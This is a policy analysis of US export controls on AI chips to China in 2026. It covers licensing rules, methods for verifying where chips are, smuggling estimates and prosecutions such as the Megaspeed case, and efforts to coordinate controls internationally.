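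*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not condone companies that use their links with it to evade other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details with American officials.

The exemption for American companies reduces the number of applications and leaves BIS dealing with parent companies it can easily reach. But it also gives American companies a commercial advantage that has little to do with whether their local competitors are honest. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same country can take delivery of the same servers. Some customers will move to the American provider for that reason alone. This may suit a government that wants the world to use American technology, but Malaysia will be harder to persuade that the rule is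 only about smuggling.

### Three invented applications

Suppose an American distributor wants to send 1,000 H200s to an internet company in Shanghai that has no military customers. The chips are below both limits, so the application qualifies for case-by-case review if the distributor provides the certifications and Nvidia's sales to China are still under the cap. The supercomputer rule may also apply. Together, a thousand H200s are too slow to count as a supercomputer at 64-bit or ordinary 32-bit precision, but they exceed the threshold if officials count the faster TF32 format. The distributor would be wise to ask BIS before signing a contract. Even with a licence, it would need chips already in stock, because Nvidia has stopped its own shipments to China.

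The Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore wants 64 H200s for its own engineers. This order is much smaller but less likely to be approved. The buyer counts as Chinese, and the case-by-case policy covers only users located in China or Macau, so BIS would presume it should refuse. Yet the subsidiary could rent up to 757 H200s from an independent data centre in Singapore without triggering the remote-access rule, if the data centre had no other Chinese customers whose use might count towards the limit. The treatment of these two orders is hard to defend on security grounds, because American officials can inspect chips more easily in Singapore than in Shanghai, and the subsidiary can rent the same computing power.

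The last applicant is a locally owned data-centre company in Malaysia that wants 2,000 B200s. The supplier needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries, though the TPP limit for China does not apply because the buyer is not Chinese. The company plans to rent 300 of the chips to a customer from Shenzhen and the rest to Malaysian banks and universities. Those 300 chips have a combined TPP of 10.8 million, below the remote-access threshold of 12 million, and 34 more would take the customer over it. An official reviewing the application would want to see the lease, the names of the data centre's owners and evidence that the banks and universities had ordered that much computing. If the local demand proved to be invented, the most likely explanation would be that the chips were going somewhere else.

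### Backlogs, bargains and promises

Case-by-case review takes time and staff. In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of licence applications. A long delay can amount to a refusal, because a data centre that waits a year for chips may open with hardware a generation old. The five-country requirement will add applications from places where most buyers previously needed no licence. Exporters may also find it harder to get advice on preparing applications. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observes that the Commerce Department is concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry.

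BIS's estimates show little sign that it has planned for the work. It expected the January rule to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An applicant could not gather evidence on worldwide factory capacity and a Chinese data centre's security in 17 minutes, and officials then have to check that evidence. The 30-day limit for the UAE list is one way to reduce delay, but without enough staff, a deadline may lead to less careful decisions.

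The revenue share creates a conflict of interest, because the government collects money only when it allows a sale. Taking 25 per cent of the price doesn't reduce the military value of an H200, so it is poor compensation if the chip isn't safe enough to sell, and the security case for charging is weak if it is. Supporters can reply that the United States should get something in return for giving up part of its advantage. That is a fair point about trade policy, but arguing this way makes it harder to persuade other governments that American licensing decisions rest on security. The linked suspensions of November 2026 have the same drawback.

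Some of the promises exporters must make are also nearly impossible to verify. BIS can compare American sales figures with Nvidia's records, and a laboratory can measure a chip. But exporters must also certify that exports to China will not use factory capacity needed for American customers, and nobody can observe what TSMC would otherwise have made. A Chinese cloud provider would have to name its intended Chinese remote users in advance, though it may have thousands of customers joining and leaving each week.

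The conditions on trained models are harder still. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Large Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition forbids this for any model trained on licensed H200s. The buyer must also keep military users from getting even indirect access to such a model, but an officer with an ordinary account on a public chatbot looks like any other customer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It could watch for published weights fairly easily, but it would have little chance of identifying such an officer.

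## Tracing shipments and catching diversion

After a licensed chip is sold, someone has to check whether the buyer kept its promises. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide this task into checking whether the chip is where it should be, whether the user is who it claims to be, and whether the use is allowed. They looked for checks that BIS could introduce within about a year and rated how reliably each would expose a state-linked buyer, a company buying through intermediaries, or a broker supplying forbidden customers.

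| Check | Question | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low | Forged papers |
| Site inspections | Location | High | Cost; staged displays |
| Fixed cameras or guided video tours | Location | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Random return of chips | Location | High | Needs a registry and trained embassy staff |
| Signal delay | Location | High | Works only while chips are running |
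| Thorough customer checks | User | Medium | Hidden owners; done only before the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Front companies |
| Audits of computing supplied | Use | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, with no trials behind them.

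### Checking the location

Any location check needs a record of which chips should be where. AI chips have serial numbers, and advanced ones also hold a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. But BIS has no central registry of owners. Licence applications and export filings show what a company has received over time, but not what is in the building now. The exception is data centres with validated end-user status, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

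Serial numbers can help investigators trace hardware. A loan filing in Shanghai listed the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 rack that a company called Shuoyao had pledged as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer, according to *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). A registry could also have given them the last declared owner.

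During a **site inspection**, officials count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with their records. Inspections require trained staff and the host country's cooperation, so they suit high-risk exports better than routine ones. They can also fail. In a case described below, US prosecutors allege that smugglers displayed non-working replicas with copied labels after shipping the real servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that machines work and look for tampered stickers. Using a running chip's key to verify its identity would be slower but much harder to fake.

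**Video inspections** are cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. An auditor can ask staff to do something unscripted to show that the picture is live. But the agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, even a perfect inspection of a Malaysian data centre would not detect chips that went elsewhere and never appeared in its records.

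BIS could instead require owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose a data centre lists 2,000 chips in its records but has secretly sold 200 of them. Twenty-two requests, for one chip each, would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had sold only 20, BIS would need more than 200 requests for the same chance.

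Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add little to normal maintenance. They cite a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips whose operator replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or nine in every 2,000. At that rate, though, 22 requests in a year would more than triple the number of removals. The proposal is practical for occasional checks on suspicious sites but would be burdensome if BIS wanted to catch small thefts everywhere.

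### Measuring distance by signal delay

The cheapest way to check a chip's location continuously is to time its reply to a message. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with the chip's secret key. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much nearer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip takes some of that time to compute its answer.

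If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, because even Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A landmark in Bangkok, only about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China. A cautious regulator would demand even faster replies, because radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre. No practical version of this test could distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian side of the strait, about a kilometre away.

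A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could also make it seem nearer. Such links could fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one that relies only on the physical limit on signal speed. The more serious risks are that someone extracts a chip's key and uses it near the landmark, or takes over the landmark itself.

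The cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate it at under $1 million for the chip's internal software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million in about 15 minutes. Developers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own location software, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

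The method cannot track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and a smuggler can keep a chip from answering. A missing reply is useful evidence only if a registry shows that the chip should have answered and an investigator then visits its owner. The researchers therefore suggest using delay checks to flag suspicious cases first, followed by video and, for the most suspicious, an inspection.

### Checking the buyer and the use

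Exporters already ask new customers for a business name, address and financial statements. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers also identify their ultimate owners, their directors, the intended use and the address of the data centre. Commercial software could then compare these details with government lists and corporate records. The software's usefulness depends on those records, and a skilled intermediary can hide behind companies in places that publish little about them.

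Resale makes shipments harder to trace. Nvidia sells some chips directly but many through server makers, a few large distributors and numerous small resellers. Nvidia is liable for a reseller's diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the plan. Wilful ignorance counts as knowledge, but a company that asked and got a plausible answer would still be hard to hold liable.

An auditor can compare a customer's declared use of the chips with its known business. This should flag a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips, but it would miss a front company in a suitable line of business, so the check gets a low rating.

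Reports from data centres give better evidence. Providers would report twice a year how much computing each customer had used. But the remote-access threshold applies to capacity at any one time, so a customer could exceed it for a month and still have an unremarkable half-year total. Auditors would also need the provider's allocation logs. Some of the most dangerous uses may need relatively little computing, so they would not stand out in the reports or the logs.

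### How many chips have reached China

In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS worked from reported cases and signs of a resale market in China, then had to judge how much smuggling had gone unreported. Because successful smuggling leaves few public traces, the top of the range is more than 20 times the bottom, which makes the range more informative than the median.

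Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but they give no range. If that is the power drawn by servers of the H100 generation, it represents about 1.2 million chips, more than eight times the CNAS median. However, CNAS counted only one year, while SemiAnalysis appears to be counting everything that has arrived.

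SemiAnalysis says it has consistently seen more chips leave the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. Much of that evidence is private, but the firm has also published an argument based on trade statistics, in which China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China.

Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that passes lawfully through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no special licence for most Chinese buyers. Freight and insurance can also widen such gaps, but by far less than 75-fold.

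SemiAnalysis replies that the prices show these are AI servers. Servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is normal for an AI server and far too high for an office server. It estimates the trade at no less than $11 billion in 2026. The prices are good evidence that expensive AI servers took those routes, but they don't show that every shipment was illegal, because some AI chips fall below the American limits and BIS has licensed others.

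The public figures also fall well short of the headline claim of 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With eight chips per server, that is 220,000 chips drawing about 0.28 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the claimed total. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and data that outsiders cannot check. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States.

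A count of known owners is consistent with either estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Some of those may be in China, but an unidentified owner is not evidence of smuggling.

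Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A thousand eight-chip H100 servers draw about 10.2 megawatts before cooling, so a smuggler who divided them among three or four buildings would probably escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for them afterwards.

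### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. According to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026), its present Singapore owner bought it on 10 November 2023. Four days later, Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner. In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba, which American rules allowed. In June 2024, its subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times report that an affiliate bought equipment worth at least $4.8 billion.

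The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two departments published this account on 16 November 2026.

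By then the affair had become a political scandal, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang. (They are not related.) Press reports also linked her to Chinese intelligence. Reuters could not verify those reports, and Beijing rejected them. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November but was back in the job when he testified to Congress in early December.

Several claims about the case have very different standing:

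| Claim | Basis | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some Nvidia chips reached China | Testimony to Congress | Jensen Huang accepts it |
| A GB300 rack was at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang | Loan filing seen by Bloomberg | Documented, but not how the rack got there |
| A front company bought over 1,000 servers for Megaspeed | US indictment | Allegation; no trial yet |
| Alice Huang made false declarations about server purchases | Singapore police investigation | Police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information |
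| Nvidia knew about diversion | Suspicion among lawmakers | Nvidia denies knowing |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack, describes its ties with Megaspeed as ordinary business, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026).

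Nvidia says it did not know, Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that the company's checks on Megaspeed had raised no "red flags". The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) notes that Megaspeed had no revenue at the time and that its ownership was unclear. Jensen Huang testified that the review covered Megaspeed's engineering ability, financing, sites and committed customers. Those checks show whether a customer can build and pay for a data centre, but they are much less useful for finding out who controls the customer or where the chips will end up.

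Supply also continued after direct sales stopped. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company continued to import Nvidia hardware after Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off. Some of the hardware may have come from resellers or from orders already under way. Nvidia's executives disagree about when Huang learned of a sales halt in October 2025, four months after the government's date for the "no sell" listing.

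### Two prosecutions

The largest case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Steven Chang, an employee there; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. At $400,000 per server, that would be about 6,250 servers and 50,000 chips. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

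On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, Sam Shao, to the case and publicly tied it to Megaspeed for the first time. They allege that Shao financed purchases and helped arrange shipments to China "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They also say Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and send them to Megaspeed.

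Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives. Shao faces up to 30 years in prison if convicted on all three counts. Scribner (2026) adds in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. Nvidia said it was cooperating with the authorities.

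The other case is smaller, but in October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents made public that December, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. The group used false shipping papers, and more than $50 million of its money came from China. American authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

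These two cases support the lower part of the CNAS range better than they support the SemiAnalysis total. Even if prosecutors prove every allegation, the cases involve about 55,000 chips in total, including some that never reached China. But prosecutors know only about the schemes that investigators discover, so this figure is a minimum for attempted smuggling.

### The agency that does the checking

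BIS is small for this work. It has fewer than 600 employees, who also write the rules and process licences for everything else the EAR covers. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave a gap. They also call the agency's technology outdated.

In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS carried out about 1,500 end-use checks in more than 60 countries. These checks covered all controlled products, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only a small share concerned AI chips. CNAS found in 2023 that one export control officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The Megaspeed inspection shows that BIS can still carry out a serious check there with local help, but the company had already been importing chips for a year by then.

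Avellar and Grunewald would therefore give much of the routine work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS. No accreditation system exists yet. Any such system would need a rule about who chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the exporter for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

### Tracking built into chips

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips, using techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. Facility inspections, company statements and measurements of signal delay could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

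The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The Act is probably one of the three, because Senator Jim Banks says in Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) that the package includes legislation from Tom Cotton, who introduced the Senate version of the Act.

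The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection looks weaker now. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's work on its own location software also suggests that tracking is feasible.

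Security is a more serious concern. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden access or a remote "kill switch" would give hackers a way into critical systems. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, which researchers soon found to be flawed. Advocates answer that a location check needs neither feature, because the chip only has to sign a short message with a key it already has, which gives nobody the power to read its data or switch it off. That answer is convincing for a simple delay check, but it would not cover a later law that added remote shutdown. Even a small piece of new software can also contain mistakes, so outside experts should test the location-check software before BIS makes it compulsory.

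The effect on privacy depends on how precise the system is. A delay measurement only places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, and the supplier usually already has the delivery address. A central registry is more sensitive, because a foreign government or a thief could learn from it where a company keeps its most valuable equipment. BIS could reduce that risk by letting manufacturers run the landmarks and report only chips that fail to respond or respond from too far away.

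Buyers may still object to any American tracking. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, though Nvidia denied the chip had them. Customers elsewhere could develop the same suspicion and buy from Huawei. But three companies that support the bill told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). All three develop location technology and would profit from the requirement.

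Their argument is still strong for the five countries where buyers have needed licences since November 2026. An honest Malaysian data centre has few ways to prove that its chips are still in the building, and a delay check would give it one at little cost. The argument is weaker for buyers in countries such as Germany and Japan, who can already get the chips with few restrictions and would gain almost nothing from tracking. BIS could start by offering faster licences to buyers in high-risk countries who accept the checks.

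## Getting other countries to apply controls

An export control is less effective if another country can supply a substitute or pass on the controlled item. For AI chips, substitutes have so far been the smaller problem. According to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If all three companies refuse to supply a Chinese buyer, it has little choice but to turn to Huawei. But Nvidia's chips may pass through several countries on the way to a customer, and careless enforcement by one government along the route is enough for them to reach a prohibited buyer.

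### Supplier states and host states

Supplier states make equipment that China cannot easily replace. Taiwan makes the chips and many of the servers, South Korea makes most of the HBM, and Japan and the Netherlands make much of the machinery used in chip factories. These governments have few companies to supervise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

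Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states matter because the chips pass through them or end up in data centres there. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). While a supplier state can help Washington by refusing a sale, a host state has to inspect cargo, track who owns the chips and investigate companies, and strict enforcement risks driving away that investment.

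### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The main international body for these controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. Non-members include China, Taiwan, the UAE and the five countries for which the United States introduced licensing in November 2026. Taiwan and Singapore nevertheless have similar lists, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

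The Wassenaar list covers computers above a set adjusted peak performance, equipment for joining computers together, specialised telecommunications equipment and products with strong encryption. The American entries 4A003 and 5A001 are based on it. The list has no equivalent of 3A090, the American entry for AI chips, and its limit for whole computers misses some of the fastest AI servers.

Each member government decides its own export licence applications and does not need the other members' permission. For the more sensitive items, a member must tell the others after it approves a sale that another member recently refused.

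CoCom, the Cold War committee that limited fibre-optic sales to the Soviet Union, was much stricter. A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive listed items to a communist country had to request an exception, and any other member could veto it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union. Companies could still cheat, though. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping submarine propellers by describing them as simpler models. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls.

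Adding an item to the control list required unanimity in CoCom, and still does in Wassenaar. One objection in CoCom could also stop a sale, whereas in Wassenaar it can only stop a new control. Wassenaar's founders also wanted to bring Russia in. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the Western allies had decided to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia is now one of the countries they most want to keep that technology from, and it can block any addition to the list.

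AI chips are especially difficult for such a body to handle. CSIS reports that adding a technology can take up to three years, partly because the full membership meets only once a year. At the recent pace of GPU progress, the best chip becomes more than four times as fast in that time. The United States rewrote its own definition of a controlled chip after one year. Members also disagree about the aim of controls. Under its founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state, but the American chip rules openly target China, which many European governments are reluctant to do.

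The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but not on AI chips. The next full meeting was due in December 2026.

Western officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", the same group without Russia. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS says any expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Replacing the arrangement would also be difficult because many countries' laws rely on its lists.

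### Parallel lists and American pressure

Governments have begun to adopt similar export controls separately. France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Norway all did so between February and October 2024, mostly for quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. SIPRI attributes the trend to Russia's veto of several additions to the Wassenaar list.

In September 2024, BIS gave other countries an incentive to join the United States in applying controls by creating a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls on certain technologies. Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted or announced such controls. The exception covers 24 technologies, and a country can qualify for some but not others. This approach is quicker than waiting for 42 governments to agree, but companies must deal with more differences between national rules. The American Chamber of Commerce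 to the European Union has pointed out that smaller companies struggle with conflicting rules.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act even when its partners do not. Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM in South Korea, for example, but American law still requires a licence to send it to China. CSIS warns that Washington may return to such "long-arm" measures if its partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

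The United States has put the same pressure on makers of chipmaking machines. In December 2024, BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls from its new foreign direct product rules for this equipment. The MATCH Act would encourage allies to adopt similar restrictions and would extend American authority over some foreign-made products. Nanos and colleagues still described it as pending on 4 December 2026.

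The foreign direct product rule is limited in practice because American agents cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest a broker in Singapore without local help. Breaking an American rule is not automatically a crime in either country, so the United States still needs other governments to have their own export control laws.

### What other governments have done

The table lists the main measures that affect computing equipment. The British and Japanese dates come from CSIS, and the EU date from Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

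| Government | Date | Legal basis | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11 March 2024 | National export control regulations | Restricts certain semiconductors and quantum computers |
| Japan | 8 September 2024 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Expands controls on semiconductors and quantum computers |
| Singapore | 27 February 2025 | Penal Code, section 424A | Charges three men with fraud over servers |
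| Taiwan | 10 June 2025 | Entity list under the Foreign Trade Act | Requires permits to send strategic goods to 601 more organisations, including Huawei and SMIC |
| Malaysia | 14 July 2025 | Strategic Trade Act 2010, section 12 | Requires permits for US-origin AI chips leaving or passing through the country |
| European Union | 15 November 2025 | Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 | Lists certain advanced chips and computers containing them |

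The **EU** update fixed a weakness in its own market. Member states could already adopt national lists, but goods move freely inside the EU. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that a company could move an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists two relevant additions, 3A501.a.16 for certain integrated circuits and 4A507 for computers, assemblies and components that contain them. The American entries 3A090 and 4A090 follow the same arrangement. But the EU lists items without naming China as the target, and each member state still decides its own licence applications.

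**Britain** keeps a separate dual-use list, based on an older EU regulation and most recently amended by Statutory Instrument 2025/1197, according to the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025). Since May 2022 Britain has also required licences for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that they are for military use in China. That could cover an ordinary server going to a Chinese military laboratory.

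Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC formally added little to the American restrictions, because both companies were already on the American Entity List. But it lets Taiwanese officials investigate and punish Taiwanese exporters under Taiwanese law. The listing came eight months after TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei processor. An earlier listing might not have kept the die from reaching Huawei, since an intermediary can hide the real customer from either government.

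**Malaysia** controls AI chips under a section of its law that applies to unlisted goods and requires exporters to give at least 30 days' notice. The permit requirement covers chips leaving Malaysia, including those only passing through, but not imports or chips that a Chinese company rents inside Malaysia. The rule's term "US origin" is an awkward fit for Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, but the government clearly meant to include them.

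**Singapore** has relied on fraud law. Prosecutors accuse three men of lying to server suppliers about who would finally receive the equipment. The case involves servers worth about $390 million, some of which went on to Malaysia. Ministers said in 2025 that Singapore was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Prosecutors can bring a fraud charge without enforcing those controls, but only if somebody lied. If a supplier never asks where the servers are going, a buyer who sends them to China may not have deceived anyone.

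### Malaysia and the rule of November 2026

Malaysia's response to the American rule has been mixed. Two days after BIS issued it, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments to check for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

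On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules properly because it did not know which companies were importing the chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for a list. The request is reasonable, but American licence files would be of limited use because most Malaysian buyers did not need a licence before November. Nvidia and the server makers have better records. Malaysia could also require importers to register, so that it would not depend on Washington for the information.

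The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The BIS rule contains neither condition, since it concerns chips going to data centres, so Anwar seems to have been describing wider trade negotiations. His position still suggests that Malaysia will help enforce controls on American products but will not join a campaign against Chinese companies.

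### Sovereignty and unequal access

Importing countries object that a foreign government can decide whether they may build AI infrastructure. The complaint grew in March 2026 over the Commerce Department's draft worldwide licensing rule. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to "sovereign" AI, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026), and much of that spending depended on Nvidia chips. The draft might have required buyers for large projects to disclose their business models and admit American inspectors.

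Officials replied that the draft was not a ban and that they wanted American AI technology to become the world standard. In November, BIS similarly said that it promotes the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while protecting national security (quoted in *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

This is a fair answer to the claim that Washington wants to deny other countries AI, but not to the complaint about unequal treatment. The March draft would have applied to American cloud companies as well as their foreign competitors, while the November rule favours the American ones.

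Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips if an international agency certified its regulation of frontier AI, and a chip registry and random audits would help detect diversion. Importing countries would then know what they had to do to get chips. But the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to favour particular countries and companies, and it has shown little interest in doing so. The agreement would also raise the question of whether China could buy the chips if it were certified.

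### China as a buyer and a supplier

China condemns the American controls but also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips itself. In July 2026 it prepared to let leading AI companies buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Each H200 a Chinese company buys could also mean a lost sale for Huawei.

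China approved the first deliveries in August through case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required each company to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. This clashes with American policy, which is lenient only towards chips used in China or Macau. Hong Kong is one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, because American export law treats it as part of China while Beijing treats it as a separate customs territory.

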